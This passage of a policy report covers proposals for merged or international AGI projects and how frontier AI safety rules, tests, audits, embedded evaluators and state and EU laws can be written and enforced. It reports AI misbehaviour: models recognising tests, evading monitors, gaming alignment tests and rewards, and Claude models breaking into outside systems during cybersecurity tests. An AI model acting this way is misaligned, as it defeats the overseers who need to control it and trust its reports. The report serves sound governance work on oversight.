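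They also expect the benefits to be modest. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers, speeding up and trying harder to steal models, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The American lead might then stay the same or shrink. They think regulation could control the worst effects of the race between Western companies, and that competition to look responsible would help. They admit this is uncertain, since good regulation is hard to write, especially in a field this new. Their case against a merger therefore depends on someone setting minimum safety standards that work.

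The authors put the chance that misaligned AI takes over below 10 per cent, and say that a higher estimate might change their view. They reject the argument that centralisation is bound to happen anyway. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but a second project can still cover its costs as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

### Replies from critics

The longest reply compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs, so more projects mean more draws. If each project has a separate 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent with three projects and 23 per cent with five. The commenter thought destroying is easier than defending, so a safe AI built three months earlier would not offer much protection. Racing makes the problem worse, but the problem exists without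 it, so minimum standards that stopped companies from cutting corners would not fully solve it.

Davidson answered that one good project may be enough. It could find a method for making AI safe and share it, or produce evidence of danger that convinces every other developer. If each of five independent projects has a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent, and the chance that at least one fails is 99 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether a safe AI can protect people from an unsafe one. Davidson thought it could at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons able to end civilisation. He later became more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

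Another commenter pointed out that the worry about concentrated power applies only if people stay in control of the AI. For anyone who thinks an AI takeover is likely, the number of projects matters less than how careful the first successful one is. Others said that if a merger slowed progress, that would be an advantage, because researchers would have more time to make AI safe. Davidson thought this was reasonable but preferred to slow down selectively, since bureaucracy also makes safety work worse.

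Several people were mainly worried about who would run the project, and thought the incoming US administration would ignore the dangers. Others asked why there should not be one global project. The authors agreed that the case for merging American and Chinese development is probably stronger than the case for merging American development alone, because no government can regulate a race between the two countries, but they thought the two were very unlikely to agree to it.

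### MacAskill's international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a version of the joint project that he thinks the United States might accept. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains this choice by arguing that AGI, like satellites, will probably be used mostly for commerce and less for weapons or pure science.

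The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential for making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but thinks it is worth it because the project could then stop for months at the most dangerous point.

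The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other founders 15 per cent, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The rest would be for sale, and only countries could vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but could not pass one without the support of at least five other founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder would have a switch that could shut them down, and each would hold only part of the encrypted model weights.

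Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a merger, but its plan also includes a licensing rule for everyone outside the project. Its draft treaty limits training runs to 10^27 floating-point operations, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest model of mid-2025, though the organisation running the project could change the limit. To train a larger model, a member would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-member countries that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Those that broke it would lose all trade related to AI.

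MacAskill tentatively prefers his design to well-regulated private companies, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

### One restricted project, many companies

Davidson and Hadshar's post and its comments also describe a mixed design. A single project would do the pre-training, test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and do only as much further training as those two tasks require. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell products, set prices or lobby politicians.

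A single joint project would end the Western race to train larger models while keeping competition over products. Companies would still face some penalty for caution, because one that spent longer testing its version for medical use could lose customers to one that didn't. They would therefore need minimum safety standards too. They might also start racing to add dangerous abilities in the later stages of training, unless the project or a regulator controlled those stages as well. The project itself would still control the most capable models, and supporters of the idea cited in the post say that someone needs to work out whether limits on its power would hold.

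Other designs restrict what the single project controls. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to keep only the most dangerous abilities inside the project, above all the ability to do AI research, and to encourage companies to develop useful ones such as forecasting. This could win over the industry and weaken the incentive to race if developers can separate the two kinds of ability, and MacAskill is unsure they can. A commenter on the Davidson and Hadshar post preferred AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's idea of a coalition training several AGIs at the same time on separate computers, so that no single system has all the power.

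### Problems that a merger leaves

A joint project still faces outside rivals, and a later section covers how close the foreign ones are. It can also have rivals inside, and Davidson and Hadshar expect some racing between teams. If an international project hires several companies, as MacAskill's plan allows, they may race to finish early and win the next contract. The member countries may also distrust each other, so the plan includes shutdown switches and divided model weights. One commenter doubted that these measures would stop governments from passing what they learned to secret projects at home.

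If every product is built on one model, a flaw that the project's testers miss also reaches all of them, and there is no independently developed model to check it against or replace it with. Davidson and Hadshar's side of the debate thought a single misaligned AI with no equal would be more dangerous than several misaligned ones in a world that also had powerful, well-behaved systems.

Setting up the project would also take time. Bostrom notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, that many such organisations are slow, and that negotiating a treaty could take a long time. Security would be hard with staff from nearly 200 countries. MacAskill's answer is to start with a small group. He thinks governments are much more likely to agree if they expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically, but that American leaders probably will not. Until the project exists, companies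 still face the full penalty for caution. They may have an extra reason to race if they expect governments to give the contract to whoever is ahead.

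## Choosing safety measures that can be written down and checked

In the worked example, inspectors could read each laboratory's safety as a number, and the risk of disaster tripled when they could not tell 0.7 from 0.5. No instrument measures a real laboratory's safety this way, so the people who write a safety floor have to choose particular measures, such as tests or security controls, and word them so that an official can decide whether a developer has complied.

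### Outcome, process and disclosure rules

An outcome rule specifies the result a developer must achieve. For example, it might forbid developers from releasing any model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer decides how to comply, so it can adopt a cheaper safeguard when one becomes available. It also cannot excuse a bad result by showing that it followed a checklist. But the rule works only if an inspector can observe the result, preferably before anyone gets hurt.

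A process rule lists things the developer must do, such as running certain tests, keeping certain safeguards switched on, or getting a named person's signature before release. Inspectors can check these in advance from records. But a developer can do everything on the list and still release a dangerous model. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and the law, borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely above 55 miles per hour and others drive dangerously below it.

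A disclosure rule requires the developer to tell the public or an authority what it has done and found. Because the rule sets no minimum, legislators can write one without agreeing on how safe is safe enough. But laboratory B could then test for less time than laboratory A and still comply, as it could under the RAISE Act, where companies would write their own plans. The rule reduces B's advantage from testing less only if customers, investors or regulators act on the disclosures.

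Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on investigations by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, gives another reason for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share technical details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Researchers at AI companies read rivals' reports to see how they handle alignment training or monitoring, but usually find too little detail to copy the method. A rule requiring that detail would lower the alignment tax for every developer that could reuse the methods.

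The form of a rule also affects how evenly it spreads the cost of safety among developers. If a process rule requires the same tests of two developers, both pay for them. Under an outcome rule, each developer spends what it thinks is enough to avoid penalties, so one that expects lax enforcement spends less than one that expects strict enforcement.

### From the easiest measures to the hardest

The measures in the table run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

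| Measure | What an inspector can check | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Access logs, encryption, whether a hired team of hackers can get in | Methods of attack that the team did not try |
| Misuse testing | How many of a set of harmful prompts get past the safeguards | New kinds of prompt, and periods when a safeguard was not working |
| Incident reporting | Whether the developer reported known incidents in time | Incidents that the developer never found |
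| Monitoring of internal use | How much of the AI's work the monitors cover, and how many staged violations they catch | Violations by a model that is trying to avoid the monitors |
| Alignment training | Whether it took place, and on what data | Whether it changed the model's behaviour in other situations |
| Evidence that a model is not misaligned | Which tests the developer ran, and how it reasoned from them | What the model would do in situations that nobody tested |

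Security is the easiest measure to check, because specialists have long experience of testing it and can show clearly whether they reached the weights. Misuse testing is nearly as straightforward, since a tester can see whether the model gave a dangerous answer and count how often. A law could require every developer to match a rate like the 4.4 per cent that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers. But a good test result doesn't show that the safeguard is running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that had gone unnoticed, and that it raised its rating of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result, though only to "low". An inspector could catch such gaps by regularly sending known harmful prompts through the system that customers use.

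A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents would work better if it also stated which records they must search, because developers can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during such tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's honest report of three incidents in July would have satisfied a rule that only required reporting.

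Frontier developers use their own models for much of their work, often before release, so a model could do harm without any customer using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes automated monitors that review the models' activity afterwards, controls that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. An inspector can test such monitors by staging violations. If the monitors catch 180 of 200 staged violations, or 90 per cent, but cover only 80 per cent of the models' work, they would catch about 72 per cent of all violations. Gaps in coverage do occur. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A model deliberately avoiding the monitors would probably escape them more often than the staged violations suggest.

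### Why alignment has no reliable pass mark

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Testers can observe what a model does but have to infer why, so any evidence that it is aligned is indirect. Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment is low has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations. For the claim about unnoticed misalignment alone, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, adversarial training experiments, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. An inspector could check many of the facts behind these claims, but there is no agreed standard for how strong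 the whole argument needs to be.

Tests may also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model in March. METR's main disagreement was that it was not sure the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect misalignment in a model that might know it was being tested.

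Rare failures are hard to find even if the model never recognises a test. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million. A test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an input, and testers would need about 3 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance. If people sent the model a billion requests, it would behave dangerously about a thousand times. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would be above 10 per cent even if developers built only models that behaved reasonably on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought most of the danger came from models with consistently bad goals, though he was not confident and agreed that rare lapses could make such models more likely.

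A developer can also train a model to pass a test without improving its behaviour more broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compared ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

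A legal pass mark would make it profitable to train models on cases like those in the test. Suppose the law requires a model to misbehave in fewer than 1 per cent of cases on a published test, and the latest models from two developers, A and B, both start at 20 per cent. A spends eight weeks on broad alignment training, after which its model misbehaves in 0.8 per cent of the test cases and 3 per cent of the cases in a separate audit. B spends one week training on cases like those in the test, after which its model misbehaves in 0.2 per cent of the test cases but 19 per cent of the audit cases. Both models pass, but B's has the better score and B can release it seven weeks earlier. A is therefore at a disadvantage because it did extra work that made its model safer in ways the test does not measure.

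LawAI calls this kind of failure governance misspecification. It occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lawmakers want. LawAI took the idea from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would score by completing the course. It scored more by driving in tight circles to collect the same power-ups repeatedly, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

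One of LawAI's legal examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the US Congress passed so that buyers of digital recording equipment would pay a royalty as part of the price. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common household devices and defined digital music recordings in a way that excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the makers of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the player because it copied its files from a hard drive. The court noted that any device could avoid the Act if the music passed through a computer first.

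Countries have exploited gaps in the wording of treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so technically they were never in orbit. The United States responded by extending its early-warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

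A proxy can be useful without being perfect. A driver who obeys the speed limit drives more slowly, even if that isn't always safest. An alignment score is a worse proxy because a developer can improve it without changing how the model behaves outside the test, and has a commercial reason to do so.

LawAI recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating each rule's purpose in its text. A regulator could apply this advice to alignment by having outsiders write the tests, keep them secret and change them regularly, and by banning developers from training on similar cases. It could also block the release of any model that fails, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

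Thresholds are easier to set for what a model can do than for how it is inclined to behave. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticises phrases such as "significant uplift" in Meta's safety framework because developers can interpret them differently. Ayobami proposes that regulators list concrete abilities for each level of risk and specify what a developer must do at each level. For example, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would be at level three of four, and its developer could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. Any task of equal difficulty would count too, so a developer could not avoid the restriction by making sure its model failed the listed ones. A developer could still miss abilities by testing half-heartedly, which is one reason to have someone outside the company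 check.

### Reading the developer's own documents

The cheapest check is to read what the developer has written. This requires only the documents and some expert time, which a regulator could pay for from its ordinary budget. A good reader can spot missing tests and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. But a reader cannot easily tell what a developer has left out, or whether the records behind a claim are accurate. A reviewer with more access can at least ask about gaps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, the company's internal review of it, written answers to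 questions, and interviews with staff.

In October 2026, METR had less material to work with when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method but kept all their conclusions.

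Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's own list of limitations supports these doubts. The company says its models may act covertly better and recognise tests more often than it believes, may change suddenly as they get larger, and may be misaligned in particular situations that are hard to find.

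A law could require developers to give a convincing written argument that their models are safe. But if that argument depends mainly on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, the developer will need a different argument for a stronger model, and METR found the alignment evidence inadequate to support one.

Anthropic removed some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them in the internal version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

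### Outside tests and audits

Outside testers use the model itself, so they can find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks that the developer missed. They need access before release, enough time and computing power, and often a version without its usual safeguards, because those can hide what the model can do. They learn little about how the company trained the model or what its staff use it for.

Testing can also cause harm. All four break-ins happened during evaluations built by an outside partner of Anthropic. The models were running without the safeguards that released models have, as is normal in cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A law that requires tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also require testers to isolate the model and confirm that the isolation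 works.

Testers may go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. A government can avoid this by paying for the tests itself, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, which has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued for regular assessments of whole companies instead of one-off tests of single models. It had already tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing all four over the same month. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. This kind of assessment is useful for a minimum safety standard because each company can see that its competitors have had to answer the same questions.

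An audit compares what a developer did with a written standard. Auditors need security logs, training records, monitoring data and interviews with staff to find skipped tests, altered records or disabled safeguards. Ayobami suggests that governments accredit auditors and require developers to hire them. Regulators would then read the auditors' reports and could audit the riskiest systems themselves. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

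Cotra thinks that much of the talk about auditing AI developers is premature. An auditor can confirm that a company encrypted its weights, but companies' claims about loss of control are too general to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists could judge both the risk and the investigators. If evaluators published only a verdict, it would be hard to tell a rigorous evaluator from one who was too friendly with the company.

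### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In his outline for legislation, Amodei lists embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei says they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

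Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. This access lets evaluators examine information that the company won't publish because it would help criminals or competitors. A later section covers other developers' pledges to admit evaluators.

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October gives an idea of what such access can reveal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and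 October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. If the law set a limit of two on this measure, honest inspectors with the same data could disagree about whether a developer had exceeded it.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk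 of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a fair reason in a race, since a company that published its best methods would lose part of its lead. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. A regulator could handle this by receiving the full version and keeping it confidential.

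Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its work there, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Gyges argues that METR still isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to decline an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

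Legislation could solve the problem of authority by giving evaluators a right of access that the company cannot cancel. Staff numbers look manageable for a narrow task. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of full-time work, so assessing six developers twice a year would need about seven people. But METR assessed only how quickly research was speeding up, and full supervision would cover far more. Making evaluators independent will probably take longer, because few people outside the industry have the expertise, and many of those who do have worked with or befriended people inside it.

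Evaluators with deep access must also protect what they learn. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator embedded in several companies would be a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them. The law should set security standards for evaluators as well as developers.

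### Writing one requirement in three ways

Suppose legislators want developers to test whether people could lose control of a model, meaning that it might act against their wishes and they could not stop it. An outcome rule might forbid developers to use or release a model that would evade its operators' control. A developer could appear to comply by training the model on cases like the official tests until it passed. It could also dispute whether an incident counted as evading control, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models show how such an argument might go. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter, and in its own assessment it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence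 that the systems were real. An outcome rule would be easier to enforce if it named definite events. It could, for example, treat any unauthorised access to an outside system as a violation, regardless of what the model had been told.

Written as a process rule, the requirement might be that the developer must test a new model for attempts to evade control, and a safety officer must approve the results, before staff use the model for internal work. The developer could comply by running a few easy tests on an early version of the model, or by getting the officer to sign the same afternoon. It could also avoid the rule by calling each new model an update to the old one.

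If the law let the developer write its own procedure, the developer could leave out the most inconvenient parts. Calvin similarly complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. To prevent such gaps, the rule could require tests on the version that staff will use, with the same tools and permissions. Outside evaluators would choose the tests, keep them secret and stage violations to see whether the developer's monitors caught them. A minimum testing period would keep B from gaining a lead by hurrying.

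A disclosure rule might require the developer to publish its tests for loss of control, their results and any serious incidents within 30 days of first using a model. A developer could comply with a report as long as Anthropic's, which ran to 186 pages, while making claims too vague to check. It could publish an average score that hid a few alarming failures, or truthfully report finding no incidents when it had hardly looked for them. The rule should therefore require each test's results, the number of transcripts searched and how the developer searched them. The regulator would receive the full report, and the public version would have to say what the developer had removed and whether any conclusion depended on it.

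## Making the measures binding through disclosure duties, standards and licences

Once legislators have chosen a measure, such as two months of testing for loss of control, they have to decide how strongly to press developers to take it, through a disclosure duty, a fixed standard or a licence. If laboratory A wants to test for two months and laboratory B would rather release at once, a disclosure duty lets everyone see that B skipped the tests, but A still pays $20 million that B saves and reaches the market two months later. Under a fixed standard, both pay for the tests, but whichever finishes them sooner still gets to market sooner. A licence can remove that advantage, because the authority controls when each laboratory may start.

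### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the most duties. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

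The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must result from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

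Developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests would probably not have counted, since they injured nobody.

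New York's original RAISE bill was stricter than California's law. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, it required developers to guard against disasters that would kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended act largely follows California's template. The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The act is still tougher than California's in some ways, as developers have 72 hours to report an incident and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for a repeated violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

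Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires leading developers to have an independent auditor check every year that they are following their own frameworks. The audit makes a developer's account of itself more believable, but the developer still decides how demanding the framework is.

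### What disclosure leaves unequal

None of these laws sets a minimum amount of testing, so B can comply by promising only two weeks. SB 53 even gives A a reason to promise less. If A's framework commits it to 90 days of testing and it stops after 60, the state can fine it for breaking its own rules, while B can stop after two weeks without being fined. A can legally lower its commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

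The fines are small compared with what a developer can gain. In the earlier example, B gained $220 million by skipping two months of tests, with $200 million from sales and $20 million from saved costs. If B had promised those tests in its framework, a $1 million fine would take back less than 0.5% of that gain.

Akerman, another law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities law, under which a company must publish the facts and buyers decide for themselves. But people who buy bad shares bear the loss, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. Published frameworks still help indirectly. A ban on materially false statements, together with SB 53's protection for staff who report dangers, makes it riskier for a developer to describe tests it never ran. Regulators also learn what careful developers already do, which they need to know before they can require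 it of everyone.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but a weaker reason to require nothing more. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the three laws may become a national standard in practice. If so, companies across the country will have the same duty to publish but can still do different amounts of safety work.

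California may soon go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on AI improving itself, and emergency powers to shut AI down.

### The European standard

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already sets extra safety duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American states set a threshold ten times higher, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold. It must then evaluate the model, including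 by having testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model secure.

These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and they normally have to use independent outside evaluators. They must file a first incident report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death.

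Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to meet all the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does.

This brings the costs of A and B closer together than the American laws do, since both must evaluate any covered model they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Their work can still be unequal, because under the Code each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept, and B can accept a level that A would consider dangerous. To equalise costs fully, a standard would have to specify the tests themselves, and perhaps the hours of expert work or the amount of computing that a developer must devote to them.

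The model duties began to apply in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If B has a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is more than the $220 million it gains by skipping its tests. But if B thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most $150 million, so it still expects to profit from skipping the tests.

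Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission can usually act only after the model is on the market.

### From the first licensing proposals to Amodei's

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues made an early and influential case for going beyond fines. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report to the government, and a way to make developers comply. Because fines punish a company after the event, they suggested that governments could try to prevent harm by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Aviation, drug manufacturing, power generation and banking are already licensed in a similar way. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other regulation looked inadequate.

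Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to a similar view three years later. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he had supported transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, and rules written too early might have missed them. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved able to find serious security flaws. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that a qualified outside body test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. He adds that much more aggressive rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

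Amodei's November outline would also require developers to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and it would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales. Without these rules, a laboratory barred from selling a dangerous model could still use it to build the next one, and so gain on a rival that held back.

The government would need clear criteria for these decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Blocking releases this way can stop a dangerous model, but it does little to remove the penalty for caution, because developer A cannot know whether another month of tests will count in its favour, and developer B may be approved with less testing. Amodei asks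 for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block but expects disputed judgement calls under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature.

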